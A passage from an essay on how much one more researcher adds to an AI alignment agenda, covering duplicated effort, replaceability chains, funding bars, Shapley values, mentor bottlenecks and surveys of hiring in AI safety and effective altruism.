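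Outsiders who enter a field on their own add no extra cost, but paying scientists to change direction is expensive. In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), Kyle Myers studied how biomedical researchers responded to US National Institutes of Health grants for particular topics, and found that getting them to change topics even slightly took a substantial amount of money. A funder who wants more people in a neglected agenda may therefore do better to look for people already close to it.

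### Duplicated effort

Economists who study long-run growth have a parameter for the possibility that researchers get in each other's way. In a common model, the number of new ideas per year is

new ideas = θ × N^λ × A^φ

where N is the number of researchers, A is the stock of existing ideas and θ sets the scale. The exponent φ describes whether past discoveries make new ones easier or harder to find. The exponent λ describes what happens when more people work at the same time. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the number of ideas. If it is below 1, some of the extra work duplicates what others are doing, an effect that economists call "stepping on toes".

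If A is held fixed, λ is the elasticity of the returns curve, so the next researcher adds λ times the average output per researcher. The table assumes that 100 researchers produce 100 results a year and shows what happens as the agenda grows. It also compares adding one person to agent foundations, which has 8 people, with adding one to interpretability, which has 122, if the two differ only in headcount.

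| λ | Results from 200 researchers | Added by the 101st researcher | Marginal value at N = 8 ÷ marginal value at N = 122 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 168 | 0.75 | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | 141 | 0.50 | 3.9 |
| 0.25 | 119 | 0.25 | 7.7 |

The ratio approaches 15 only as λ approaches zero, so duplication can produce agent foundations' fifteenfold advantage only if colleagues repeat nearly all of one another's work. Otherwise, most of the advantage must come from interpretability having used up more of its good problems.

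The Soviet influx allows a rough estimate of λ. If the émigrés' papers are a fair measure of the effort they added, λ is approximately the rise in total output divided by the émigrés' own output. For 1992–2008 that is 284 divided by 432, or about 0.66, but the 95 per cent range is wide, from −0.1 to 1.4. For the 1990s alone the estimate is −0.6. Duplication can't produce a negative value, because repeating existing work doesn't reduce total output. Something else, such as the loss of research posts, would have to explain it.

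*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and colleagues, 2020) found that doubling the density of computer chips had come to take more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. It also estimated that research productivity across the American economy halves about every 13 years.

These figures describe the average researcher and don't show how much of the decline comes from duplication. If λ is 1, chip research became 18 times harder. If λ is 0.75, an 18-fold increase in staff would by itself halve output per person, and the work became only about 9 times harder. The distinction matters to a newcomer because duplication eases if researchers coordinate better or some of them leave, whereas a shortage of easy problems remains no matter how few people work in the field.

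The model may also be wrong. Charles Jones, who did much to develop it, wrote in 2005 that its standard form is elegant but that "we have little reason to believe that it is correct" (quoted in Borjas and Doran). Even if it is correct, a single value of λ would have to cover both the mathematicians who lost their posts and the chemists who drew in a generation of new inventors.

### What carries over to alignment

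Alignment has so far resembled chemistry more than 1990s mathematics, because it has been able to add research jobs. The technical field roughly doubled between 2022 and 2025, and a newcomer to a growing field doesn't have to displace anyone. This may not hold for every agenda. Agent foundations has three small groups, and if their budgets are fixed, an extra researcher could displace another, much as Soviet émigrés displaced other mathematicians.

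Journal space is less of a constraint for alignment researchers, since they can put their work online, but they still need people to read it. Borjas and Doran suggest that the attention of leading researchers may limit progress even where researchers can share ideas freely. An interpretability paper is unlikely to make a model safer if no engineer at an AI company has time to read it.

The researchers in these studies were also far from typical. The Soviet émigrés in America published four times as much as the average American mathematician, and the scientists whose deaths Azoulay and colleagues studied were in the top 5 per cent of their profession. A median entrant to an alignment agenda will probably displace fewer people and attract fewer followers. It would be wrong to credit that person with growth close to what followed the German chemists' arrival, especially since much of that growth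 took 20 years to appear.

We also can't infer much from the work on star scientists about the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's exit from agent foundations. The scientists' deaths had nothing to do with whether their research was promising, whereas the institute had lost confidence in its approach.

Repeating these studies within a single agenda would be close to impossible. Suppose 8 researchers produce an average of 10 results a year, a ninth would add one more, and the yearly number varies as if results arrived at random. Distinguishing the ninth researcher's contribution from chance would take about 80 years of data from before they joined and 80 from after. The economists could detect effects of a few per cent because they compared tens of thousands of researchers or subfields.

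Finally, counts of papers and patents don't measure reductions in risk. Suppose that a newcomer to interpretability publishes three papers a year and that other interpretability researchers publish three fewer as a result. A study like Borjas and Doran's would report no gain. But if each of the newcomer's papers lowers the risk by 2 units and each lost paper would have lowered it by 1, the newcomer adds a net reduction of 3 units a year. If the displaced researchers do equally valuable work in another agenda, the net reduction is 6 units. If they take jobs that make AI more dangerous, the newcomer's arrival could increase the risk overall.

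## Replaceability: what would have happened without this person

Replaceability is the extent to which someone else would have done similar work. 80,000 Hours introduced it with the example of a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations. If this surgeon had turned the job down, the hospital would probably have hired someone else, who would have saved most of the same patients. On this view, if the other surgeon would have saved 90 of them, the surgeon who took the job saved 10 additional lives rather than 100.

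One subtraction is not enough, because it covers only one hospital. After losing the job, the other surgeon works somewhere else, perhaps in a post that a third surgeon would otherwise have filled, and the patients there count too.

### Following the chain of displaced people

Suppose a newcomer wins a post in an alignment agenda and produces 10 units of value there. The runner-up would have produced 8 in that post, but instead joins another group and produces 6. That group would otherwise have hired a third person, who would have produced 5 there but now works outside the field and produces 1.

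| | With the newcomer | Without the newcomer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The newcomer's post | 10 | 8 (runner-up) | 2 |
| The other group's post | 6 (runner-up) | 5 (third person) | 1 |
| Outside the field | 1 (third person) | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 17 | 13 | 4 |

On the simplest view, the newcomer adds 10. Comparing the newcomer only with the runner-up gives 2. Counting the full chain gives 4, because the newcomer's arrival also improves the other group's staff and frees the third person to do something else. None of these figures accounts for the value of what the newcomer would have done otherwise. If the alternative was work worth 3 outside the field, taking the post is better by only 1. If the alternative was a post in another agenda, that post has its own chain, and the newcomer should compare the two totals.

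*Counterfactual impact when your coworkers share your values* describes a similar chain of hires across three charities. A software developer joins Charity A, so the runner-up goes to Charity B, and the developer B would have hired goes to Charity C in place of someone who wasn't fully qualified. The first developer can improve all three organisations even if they are barely better than the runner-up.

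The sum becomes simpler if each person would be equally productive in any post. Suppose the newcomer would always produce 10, the runner-up 8 and the third person 5. Within the field, the chain adds up to (10 − 8) + (8 − 5), or 10 − 5. The runner-up's output cancels out because the runner-up works in the field either way. If q is the newcomer's output and r is the output of the replacement-level researcher, who only just gets a post and drops out when someone more able enters, then

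rise in the field's output = q − r

plus whatever the replacement-level researcher goes on to do elsewhere. The newcomer's lead over the runner-up doesn't matter.

In the logarithmic model of a field of 1,100 people, the median entrant was worth about 10 microdooms, a person at the 90th percentile of prospects 33, and a person at the 10th percentile 3. If the number of posts is fixed and the new entrant displaces the person at the 10th percentile, the median entrant adds 7 microdooms and the stronger candidate 30. Replaceability therefore reduces the estimate by 30 per cent for the median entrant and by less than 10 per cent for the stronger candidate, while someone who barely gets in adds almost nothing.

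### Four views and a simulation

A forum contributor used simulations to compare four ways of allowing for replaceability. The naive view counts everything a person produces in a job. The single-comparison view subtracts what the runner-up would have produced in that job. The replacement view instead subtracts the output of the replacement-level person, a concept borrowed from the baseball statistic "wins above replacement". The full accounting compares everyone's total output with and without the person. The contributor called this the God view because only an omniscient being could calculate it outside a simulation.

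Sports teams face the same problem. Suppose a hockey team can sign a star left winger or an equally good right winger. Its best left winger is already close to a star and its best right winger is middling, so comparing each signing only with the best current player in that position favours the right winger. But the team's worst left winger is a liability, while its worst right winger is quite good. Signing the left winger may help more, because the worst left winger would then drop out of the team.

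Each simulation had two fields, in which people varied in talent and jobs varied in how much they multiplied the holder's talent. People took jobs in order of talent, starting with the best job, until the jobs ran out. The program then picked one employed person at random from each field, treated the pair as one individual's prospects in the two fields, and recorded which field each view favoured. It did this 10,000 times for each scenario. The table gives the percentage of runs in which each view favoured field A.

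| Scenario | Naive | Single comparison | Replacement | Full accounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical fields | 50 | 51 | 50 | 50 |
| A has more talented people | 70 | 62 | 62 | 62 |
| A has ten times as many people and jobs | 51 | 26 | 53 | 49 |
| A has five times as many people for the same number of jobs | 68 | 56 | 56 | 57 |

When the fields differ only in size, neither is better. The larger one comes out ahead 49 per cent of the time under the full accounting, but only 26 per cent of the time under the single-comparison view. This is because people in a small field are further apart in ability. If ten people hold jobs and their outputs are evenly spaced from 55 to 100, each produces 5 more than the next. With a hundred people over about the same range, the gap is about 0.5. A single comparison therefore makes a job in the small field look ten times as valuable. Yet in both fields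 the average jobholder produces 25 to 28 more than the person who just misses out, so the full chains are worth about the same.

Someone comparing agent foundations with interpretability could easily count the smaller agenda's size twice. If the 8 people in agent foundations and the 122 in interpretability covered the same range of ability, the gap between one person and the next would be about fifteen times as wide in agent foundations. That gap already reflects the agenda's small size, so multiplying it by neglectedness would count the size again.

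When field A has more talented people, a randomly chosen jobholder there produces more, but the person who drops out would have produced more too. Someone who takes the naive view overlooks this and chooses field A too often.

These percentages show how often a view favours a field, not how often it matches the full accounting for a particular person. When the fields are identical or differ only in size, a coin toss would score about 50 per cent and so appear to do well. The 26 per cent figure does show a bias, but the replacement view's good scores don't prove that following it would lead individuals to the right choice.

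The contributor warned that the code might contain errors, and put only a 15 per cent probability on people having noticeably more impact if they adopted the replacement view. In reality, employers don't always choose the best candidate, and a vacancy may take a long time to fill. It is also unclear which group the replacement-level person should come from. For a post in agent foundations, the group might be the few people already in the agenda, everyone in AI safety, or every mathematician who would take the job.

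### Why 80,000 Hours retreated from the argument

By 2015, 80,000 Hours had come to regret how some people used the surgeon example. In its article *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think*, Benjamin Todd still accepted that a person's true impact is usually smaller than it appears, but argued that nobody could say in general how much smaller. If a good candidate turns down a skilled job, the employer may find nobody suitable at the same salary and leave the post empty, or may hire someone much worse at the job. If the candidate accepts, the person who would otherwise have got the job can do useful work elsewhere.

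The simple argument had discouraged at least one person from pursuing research. In *The Bittersweetness of Replaceability*, the writer describes planning to become an infectious disease researcher and then concluding that competing for a research job would be futile. They considered their own laboratory work mediocre, so they may well have been right that they would add little in such a job. But the argument would have discouraged a far more able student too. Todd apologised for any such discouragement, and noted that 80,000 Hours may itself have lost applicants this way.

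Todd also rejected replaceability as an excuse for harmful work. If a replacement would do half as much harm, the person who takes the job is still responsible for the other half. Todd added that most non-consequentialist moral theories, which don't judge actions by their consequences alone, forbid harming someone even if another person is about to do it anyway. A harmful job may also have worse consequences than it seems to, because it can damage a person's character and reputation or encourage others to do the same. A researcher who speeds up the development of dangerous AI therefore can't excuse the harm by saying that someone else would have taken the job.

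In a later 80,000 Hours interview, *Benjamin Todd on what the effective altruism community most needs*, Todd thought it quite possible for the top candidate in a hiring round to have twice the impact of the marginal one. Comparing the two would then reduce the top candidate's impact by only half. A large number of applicants doesn't show that the top two are alike, because if ability has a long upper tail, the gaps are widest at the top. This is a reasonable point, but an offer doesn't prove that a candidate has a large lead. Employers judge ability imperfectly, so the person who comes first out of hundreds has probably had some luck in the assessment.

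Todd also argued that the two main corrections balance each other. If somebody equally good would have taken the job, accepting it frees that person for other work. If nobody would have, the job's whole output counts. Either way, adding one more able person to the field gets more work done. The interviewer, Arden Koehler, objected that this fails if the field has only a hundred good posts, all of them full, because the person freed would have nothing useful to do. Todd agreed that people would be more replaceable in that case, though those who missed out could still earn money and donate some of it. In the chain above, this is the difference between a third person who produces 1 outside the field and one who produces nothing.

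Todd guessed that replaceability might halve a person's impact, but thought this mattered less than uncertainty about how good the organisation is or how well the person fits the job. It matters even less when choosing between two agendas in which the person would be equally replaceable.

### How many posts one more applicant creates

The chain assumed a fixed number of posts. Economists would expect the number to respond when one more person wants to work in a field. 80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* works through the textbook version. An extra applicant pushes pay down very slightly, which leads employers to create some posts and some existing workers to leave. The number of people in the field rises by

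s = e_d ÷ (e_s + e_d)

where e_d is the percentage by which employers increase hiring when pay falls by one per cent, and e_s is the percentage by which the number of willing workers shrinks. If the two are equal, s is 0.5. If employers respond twice as strongly as workers, it is two thirds.

One extra applicant usually doesn't affect pay. But if 1,000 extra applicants would lead employers to create 500 posts, each applicant creates half a post on average, even though most change nothing and a few happen to prompt an employer to hire.

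The value of s varies widely between occupations. It is close to zero for British barristers, because the profession limits the number of training places. In banking it is probably below 0.5, since bankers can easily switch industries when pay falls. In charities it may lie between 0.5 and 1, because the staff care about the work and are slower to leave. The essay bases these figures mainly on reasoning, because economists have few good estimates for individual industries.

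Some employers seem to have no fixed number of posts. Kuhn's *Replaceability arguments are overblown* gives the example of Jane Street, a trading firm that at the time hired as many good people as it could find. If so, taking a job there adds a whole person, so s is 1. Kuhn also thought hiring was too opaque for anyone to work out what would have happened otherwise.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, was not persuaded by either point. In a comment under Kuhn's essay, he argued that a firm's hiring standard depends on how crowded its sector is. As more able people enter finance, an extra trader earns less for the firm, so the firm gradually becomes choosier. A firm that hires everyone above a standard is therefore still responding to supply and demand. He also argued that the difficulty of tracing the effects doesn't justify assuming that accepting a job adds one whole worker. Christiano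 is probably right about the long run. But Todd points out that a start-up with 50 staff and room for 1,000 may take years to reach its limit, and few people stay in one job for longer than that.

Christiano had also considered displacement beyond a single field. Someone who loses one job takes another and displaces someone else, and so on until nobody can trace the effects. In a large and efficient labour market, the result is much the same whichever job the newcomer takes, because the economy gains one worker with their skills and those skills go to their best-rewarded use. The newcomer's choice matters mainly because it slightly changes what kinds of work people are collectively willing to do. Christiano noted that this reasoning does not hold for people whose values are so unusual that nobody else would consider the jobs they take. That exception probably applies to some alignment research,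 especially in the smallest agendas.

The economists' estimate and the replacement view fit into one formula. An entrant who creates s of a post displaces 1 − s of a replacement-level researcher, so

rise in the field's output = q − (1 − s) × r

In the discussion of Kuhn's essay, Todd put s between 0.2 and 0.8 for ordinary job markets. If q is 10 microdooms and r is 3, the median entrant adds between 7.6 and 9.4, so the exact value of s within that range matters little. An entrant who is no better than the replacement-level researcher adds between 0.6 and 2.4, a fourfold difference. People close to the hiring threshold therefore have the most reason to find out whether an employer's headcount is fixed.

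How grant-makers set pay also affects s. If a funder has a fixed budget and pay falls by one per cent, the same money covers about one per cent more researchers, so e_d is about 1. If researchers care much more about the work than the pay, so that e_s is only 0.25, then s is 0.8. But if the funder pays everyone the same stipend, extra applicants don't lower pay, so the budget covers a fixed number of people and s is zero.

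### Displacement at the funding bar

Many alignment researchers apply for project grants instead of jobs. Suppose that a funder can afford six projects of equal cost, and that the best six applications are worth 20, 15, 12, 9, 7 and 5. If a new application worth 14 arrives, the funder will support it in place of the project worth 5, so the total rises from 68 to 77 and the new application adds 9. Comparing it with the next best project, worth 12, would understate its contribution as 2, because the funder will still support that project.

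The value of another fundable project therefore depends on the funding bar, which is the quality of the weakest project that funders will still support. The Long-term Future Fund's *The grant decision boundary* describes disguised versions of applications that the fund narrowly approved or rejected. One is for a six-month stipend to continue independent research in AI safety. A newcomer who requests a similar stipend for similar work may be competing with someone much like them, and if the budget is fixed, the field gains little from choosing one over the other.

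A funder may also have money left over after supporting everything above its bar. A new project then displaces nobody this year, but it still uses money that the funder could have spent later. The estimate should subtract the value of whatever that money would eventually have paid for, which is probably a project near the funder's future bar.

An application may use up a funder's staff time rather than its money. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the organisation was on track to commit over 1 billion dollars to AI safety that year, up from 351 million in 2025. It still expected to refuse many good proposals and named staff time as the main limit on its impact. An application to such a funder displaces whatever its staff would otherwise have had time to assess. The displaced project could be excellent, since nobody has yet judged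 it against the funder's bar.

### When the replacement has other priorities

Researchers in different agendas often disagree about what a piece of work is worth, whereas everyone in the chain agreed. Suppose the post comes with a free choice of topic, and the newcomer would work on natural abstractions while the runner-up would work on sparse coding. The runner-up might value their own work at 8, while the newcomer values it at only 3. If the newcomer values their own work at 10, they would estimate that taking the post gains 7, instead of the 2 they would get using the runner-up's figure.

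The same disagreement makes the rest of the chain less valuable to the newcomer. Another forum contributor pointed out that the people a newcomer displaces go on to serve their own priorities, and that each further person in the chain is less likely to share the newcomer's. This discount has a limit, because if a tenth of the community ranks the newcomer's cause first, work further along the chain should keep about a tenth of its value on average. At that limit, the two later gains of 1 become 0.1 each. The newcomer would then value the whole chain at 7.2, while someone who values both agendas equally would value it at 4.

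People with unusual priorities therefore have reason to prefer posts where most of their effect comes from their own work, including posts that would otherwise stay empty. They also have reason to be careful, because a newcomer who thinks the runner-up's agenda is worth much less may know less about it, and the 7.2 is only as reliable as that judgement. The contributor considered applying to the organisations one values least, so that their likely recruits might move to better causes, but rejected the idea because it would mean misleading the employer.

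### Projects that researchers start themselves

When a researcher starts a project that nobody else would have started, there is no runner-up to compare them with. *Counterfactual impact when your coworkers share your values* recommends looking for such openings, such as a new line of work within an existing job that needs an unusual mix of skills. It also recommends caution about vacancies that nobody wants, since the job may damage people's health. If the project would not otherwise have existed, the estimate has to include all of its output and all the resources it uses.

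Timaeus, an alignment research organisation, started with a grant of 143,000 dollars in August 2023. According to Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026), Timaeus grew and later merged with Resolution, which received 160 million dollars from Coefficient Giving, the funder's largest AI safety grant up to then. Manifund, a funding platform, offers this as evidence that its early grants worked. It is fair evidence that a small project can become a large one, but Manifund chose the example because it had succeeded. Estimating the grant's marginal value also requires knowing whether another funder would have stepped in, what else the founders would have done, and where the money would otherwise have gone.

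For larger projects, what the money could have achieved elsewhere matters more. Project Tailwind, Coefficient Giving's programme for people founding AI safety organisations, offers between $200,000 and $2 million at the earliest stage, according to Manifund, and $20 million or more to organisations ready to expand. A founder who takes $2 million needs to achieve more than the same money would have achieved if spent on projects just good enough to be funded. Advice from senior researchers could also have helped someone else. Suppose a project produces 10 units of value. If its grant would have produced 3 units elsewhere, and its mentor could have raised another newcomer's output by 2, the project adds 5.

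### Sharing credit is different from deciding what to do

Suppose a founder and a mentor complete a project worth 10, and it would have failed if either had been absent. Each of them therefore made a difference of 10. Both figures are correct, but a funder who added them together would think the project had produced 20.

The Shapley value, a measure from cooperative game theory, divides the total without counting anything twice. Each participant's share is the average amount they add on joining, taken over every possible order in which the participants could join. The founder adds nothing if they join first, because the project still lacks a mentor, and 10 if they join second, so their share is 5. By the same reasoning, the mentor's share is also 5.

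Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, lists the attractive properties of the Shapley value. The shares always add up to the total, people who contribute equally get equal shares, and nobody gains by waiting to join last. It also handles cases where counterfactual impact seems too low. Newton and Leibniz each invented calculus, so removing either one would have changed little. Each therefore has a counterfactual impact near zero, but the Shapley value gives each of them half the credit.

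Sempere went further and proposed that people should choose the option with the highest Shapley value. Suppose twenty people can either work together on a project worth 100 that needs all of them, or work alone on projects worth 10 each. If each person expects the other nineteen to join, joining adds 100 and working alone adds 10. People who choose whichever adds more will all join, and the group will achieve 100 when it could have achieved 200. Each person's Shapley share of the joint project is 5, so people who maximised their Shapley value would work alone and achieve the 200.

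*Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* (2026) restates an earlier case from the philosopher Derek Parfit that points the other way. Four people can save 100 lives, but only if all four take part, and one of them could instead save 50 lives alone. Each person's share of the rescue is 25 lives, so someone who maximised their share would leave to save the 50. If the other three are already committed, that choice saves 50 people and lets 100 die. Comparing what happens with and without that person gives the right answer, which is to stay.

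Suppose instead that each of the four could save fifty people alone. They would save 200 people separately but only 100 together. The essay argues that counterfactual reasoning still works, because if one person refused to join, the others would see that the joint rescue was hopeless and go their own way too. That is true if they find out in time. If each expects the others to join regardless and they can't communicate, all four may reason correctly and still save only 100. They need a chance to agree on a plan, so that they can compare the joint plans directly without dividing the credit.

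Some people still defend the Shapley value as a guide to action. *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* calls it indisputably correct where people cooperate. One defender commented that funders deal with each other repeatedly and adjust to each other's choices, so few decisions are settled. This is a good reason to predict how others will respond, but a full counterfactual comparison already includes their responses. Another commenter proposed treating settled decisions as fixed and calculating Shapley values only among people who are still deciding. In Parfit's case, three of the four people have already committed, so this method correctly credits the last person with all hundred lives.

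A more direct objection to using the Shapley value to decide whether to join an alignment agenda is that it gives each of N interchangeable researchers the average value, V(N)/N. In the invented agenda where five researchers solve 20 sub-problems, each has a Shapley value of 4, although the fifth raised the total by only 2.

The same gap appears in hiring. Suppose an organisation has one post worth 100 and seven equally good applicants who would otherwise be idle. The organisation's Shapley value is 87.5 and each applicant's is about 1.8. (Sempere's figures of 85.7 and 2.4 are for six applicants.) An eighth equally good applicant would change nothing by applying, yet would get a Shapley value of 1.4.

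Shapley values are better suited to dividing credit after the event, for instance when a funder wants to reward everyone behind a successful project. A commenter on the 2026 essay noted that Parfit wanted a rule for making decisions, while some of the people the essay criticised were asking who deserved credit. Even for credit, the shares depend on how one counts the participants. In one of Sempere's examples, a charity's reminders lead 500,000 more people to use a government's vaccination service. The charity's share is 250,000 people if the government counts as one participant, but about 45,000 if it counts as ten agencies, all of them essential, even though the reminders had the same effect. In *Shapley values II*, Sempere (2020) later outlined an impossibility theorem showing that every method of dividing credit has some unsatisfactory feature.

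## Whether researchers, money or mentors are the bottleneck

The founder and the mentor each made the other more valuable, because their joint project would have failed if either had been missing. Inputs like these are called complementary. An alignment agenda has several: researchers, people who can supervise them, money, and grant-makers to allocate it. The returns curve V(N) depends only on the number of researchers, so it can't show how much the next one will achieve if supervision or money is short.

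### Complementary inputs and shadow prices

Suppose an agenda has ten mentors, each can supervise four junior researchers, and a junior without a mentor achieves nothing. With J juniors and M mentors,

productive juniors = the smaller of J and 4M

If 45 juniors are available, 40 have mentors and five do not. A 46th junior adds nothing unless they replace a weaker junior among the 40. An eleventh mentor adds four productive juniors. A twelfth adds only one, because only one junior is still without a mentor, and a thirteenth adds none. By then the bottleneck (the input whose shortage most limits output) has moved from mentors to juniors.

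In practice, inputs can usually replace one another to some extent. A junior can learn from papers and colleagues, and may produce useful work alone. The table compares the strict case with two looser ones. In the last case, output is 2√(J × M), which again gives 40 units for 40 juniors and 10 mentors.

| How juniors depend on mentors | Added by the 46th junior | Added by the 11th mentor |
|---|---|---|
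| Without a mentor, a junior produces nothing | 0 | 4 |
| Without a mentor, a junior produces a quarter as much | 0.25 | 3 |
| Output is 2√(J × M) | 0.47 | 2.07 |

Each figure in the table is a shadow price, the amount by which the best achievable output would rise with one more unit of that input. A shadow price of zero means the agenda already has more of that input than it can use. The input can still be essential, since an agenda with no juniors at all would lose all 40 units of output.

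The last row also shows a weakness in estimates based on a field's past growth. If the numbers of juniors and mentors both double, output doubles, so the elasticity is 1 and there are no diminishing returns. If only the number of juniors doubles, output rises by 41 per cent, and the next junior adds about half as much as the average junior. Fields usually gain mentors and money as they gain juniors, so a curve fitted to their history overstates what a newcomer adds if they bring neither supervision nor money.

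In a forum discussion about whether AI safety is short of people, one commenter objected to the word "constrained" because more money and more people would each get more work done. In a factory where every product has to pass through every machine, by contrast, only speeding up the slowest machine raises output. The commenter thought that calling AI safety "talent-constrained" could only mean that people had a higher marginal return than other inputs. That difference might be small, because funders can move money between training new researchers and employing existing ones, depending on which looks better.

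Another commenter replied that the two cases differ only in degree. In the factory, only one machine has a positive shadow price. Elsewhere, several inputs may have positive shadow prices, with one far higher than the others. This seems right, so the useful question is how unequal the returns are. Funders can even out the returns only for inputs that money buys quickly. This year, they can pay for another hundred stipends, but they can't produce a researcher with ten years of alignment experience.

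### From a funding gap to a skills gap

Effective altruists at first believed that their causes mainly lacked money, and many took well-paid jobs to donate, a practice called earning to give. By the time Todd published *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps* (2015), large funders, especially Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), had entered several of these causes. They funded new jobs faster than people could acquire the skills to fill them.

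The people who coined the term "talent constrained" used it for organisations where someone who could get an important job would typically contribute more by taking it than by earning to give. The definition doesn't cover how many people could get such jobs, but many readers thought it did. *Thoughts on 80,000 Hours research* describes an applicant who had heard about talent gaps and expected that a generally capable person would find work fairly easily. According to *The career and the community*, a 2019 essay, the phrase led talented graduates to look for jobs they couldn't get, and some became disillusioned with the movement.

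In *Think twice before talking about ‘talent gaps’* (2018), 80,000 Hours accepted part of the blame and proposed talking about specific skills instead. Its examples for AI included machine learning researchers who could do field-defining work and operations staff who could run a small non-profit. When such people are scarce, most applicants can expect rejection, because the posts are hard to fill when few people fit them. Employers typically accept between 1 and 10 per cent of applicants, so one that accepts three times its usual share will still reject at least 70 per cent.

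Raising pay to relieve a staff shortage can be expensive. Suppose an employer has ten staff on equal pay and must offer 10 per cent more to attract an eleventh. If fairness requires the same rise for everyone, the hire adds 2.1 old salaries to the wage bill, 1.1 for the newcomer and 1 in rises for the others. *A framework for thinking about the EA labor market* argues that labour shortages generally follow when employers hold wages down. This plausibly explains a shortage of managers who could earn far more in business. It explains less about a shortage of experienced alignment researchers, since higher pay at one organisation would mostly draw them from another.

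### What employers said a hire was worth

One way to compare the shadow prices of people and money is to ask employers how much money they would accept in place of a member of staff. 80,000 Hours' *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?* (2017) surveyed 38 people, mostly leaders of effective altruism organisations. It asked how much money would have made up for the loss if a typical recent hire had been unavailable to them or anyone else for three years. 80,000 Hours' *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (2018) put a very similar question to 37 people. Between 23 and 27 people answered each version.

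| Compensation required | 2017 median | 2018 median | 2018, 10th to 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior hire | $1,000,000 | $3,000,000 | $380,000 to $20,000,000 |
| Junior hire | $250,000 | $450,000 | $60,000 to $3,210,000 |

80,000 Hours described the two years' answers as very similar, although the median for a senior hire had tripled. The answers were so few and varied so widely that a slightly different group of participants could easily have caused the change.

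The 2018 survey also asked how much Open Philanthropy should pay to bring in one more person able to get a technical AI safety job at OpenAI, DeepMind or the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The median of the 18 answers was $2.5 million. This figure comes closest to estimating the value of an alignment researcher, but it depends on what each respondent thought Open Philanthropy would otherwise do with the money.

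Answers to another question from 2017 were less dramatic. Leaders estimated that doubling their funding would let them do 28 per cent more good, and that doubling their pool of applicants would let them do 49 per cent more. Both figures are averages weighted towards larger organisations. If output follows a power curve in each input, they imply elasticities of about 0.36 for money and 0.58 for applicants, so more applicants would help more, but money would still help. The two elasticities add up to nearly 1, which is roughly what one would expect if money and people were the main inputs and organisations could grow without becoming less efficient.

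Critics noticed that employers who valued a hire in the millions were hiring rather slowly. *Many EA orgs say they place a lot of financial value* (2018), a forum post by 80,000 Hours, described this tension. One possible explanation is that if an organisation produces $10 million of value a year, a hire who adds $1 million raises its output by only 10 per cent, and its managers may have more urgent work than hiring.

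80,000 Hours returned to the dispute in *Why do some organisations say their recent hires are worth so much?* (2019). It thought the leaders had quite probably made mistakes. Most had given the question a couple of minutes, and it is easier to picture losing a colleague than everything one might do with a few million dollars and the time no longer spent managing that colleague.

Even a careful answer could be high for reasons that have little to do with the hire. The compensation an employer demands is

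compensation = value of the hire ÷ value of an extra dollar to that employer

Suppose a researcher does as much good as $200,000 given to a typical good project. An employer that can already raise all the money it needs may think an extra dollar for itself does only a tenth as much good as a dollar given to that project. It would then ask for $2 million to give up the researcher. A donor who inferred that the researcher was worth $2 million in donations to other projects would overestimate the researcher's value by a factor of ten.

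The cost of management time can also turn small differences in output into large differences in value to the employer. In 80,000 Hours' illustration, every hire uses $100,000 of a manager's time. Three candidates would produce $150,000, $110,000 and $100,000 of value, so their net contributions are $50,000, $10,000 and nothing. The first produces 36 per cent more than the second but is worth five times as much to the employer. The cost of a manager's or mentor's time therefore gives employers a good reason to leave a post empty even when they have plenty of applicants.

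Finally, the question was about people who had already been hired and trained, so the figures don't account for the resources needed to hire and train an applicant. 80,000 Hours advised readers not to base career decisions on the exact figures, which still seems right.

A later survey, Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 Talent Need Survey*, separated the value of a person from the value of a filled post. It questioned 25 people at a meeting of effective altruism leaders. On average, they would have wanted $88,737 to accept their second choice for a junior post instead of their first, and $272,222 to leave the post empty. For a senior post, the figures were $455,278 and $1.45 million. In both cases, the extra value of the first choice over the second was a little under a third of the value of filling the post.

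These figures fit the surgeon example, in which most of the benefit would have occurred anyway, but they leave out what the second-choice candidate does elsewhere. A few very high answers raised the averages, and several respondents found the questions too difficult. Most importantly, the respondents were mainly people who build and fund the effective altruism movement, so their answers may not apply to alignment teams.

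### Recent evidence from alignment

More direct evidence comes from MATS Research, which runs a training programme that places newcomers with experienced AI safety researchers. In the last quarter of 2025 it interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, mainly in technical AI safety. The interviewees described a situation much like the example of ten mentors. They said plenty of talented juniors were arriving, but each senior researcher could supervise only a few well, even where there was money for more.

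Employers responded by hiring only people who would need little supervision. They relied most on having worked with a candidate or on a recommendation from a researcher they trusted, because a hiring mistake would be too damaging. Some larger organisations did have the capacity to take on more people, but internal headcount limits prevented it.

Most employers interviewed wanted "iterators", researchers who run experiments quickly within an existing agenda. A majority of the technical organisations expected "connectors", who create new agendas, to become more valuable within two years as AI takes over more of the routine experiments. A connector resembles an additional mentor, because a new agenda gives other people something to work on. But it is harder to tell in advance who will become a connector. Employers said that a three-month fellowship was often too short to show whether someone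 could work independently.

MATS describes its report as a synthesis of impressions rather than a quantitative study. It also has an interest in the result, since it trains researchers and receives money from several of the field's main funders. The finding that employers rely on fellowships to identify good candidates suits MATS. MATS is somewhat more credible when it reports that the field can't absorb many of the juniors it already has, because that finding suits it less well.

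Zurek's *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026) reviews published work on hiring in the field up to April 2026. Zurek expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to complete research fellowships in 2026, although many programmes accept under 3 per cent of applicants. Low acceptance rates alone are weak evidence of wasted talent, because one person may apply to ten programmes. Many programmes also admitted fewer people than they had room for, which is more telling and suggests either very high standards or difficulty in judging applicants.

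There are many fellows for each new job. If the September 2025 headcount of 1,100 people grew by 21 per cent in a year, the field would gain about 230 posts, or one for every nine to eleven fellows. The true ratio is probably better, because the headcount missed many people, funding has grown quickly, some posts become free when people leave, and some people complete more than one fellowship. MATS reports that 80 per cent of its pre-2025 participants went on to work in AI safety, but it would be risky to assume the same rate for the much larger group finishing in 2026, most of whom attended less prestigious programmes.

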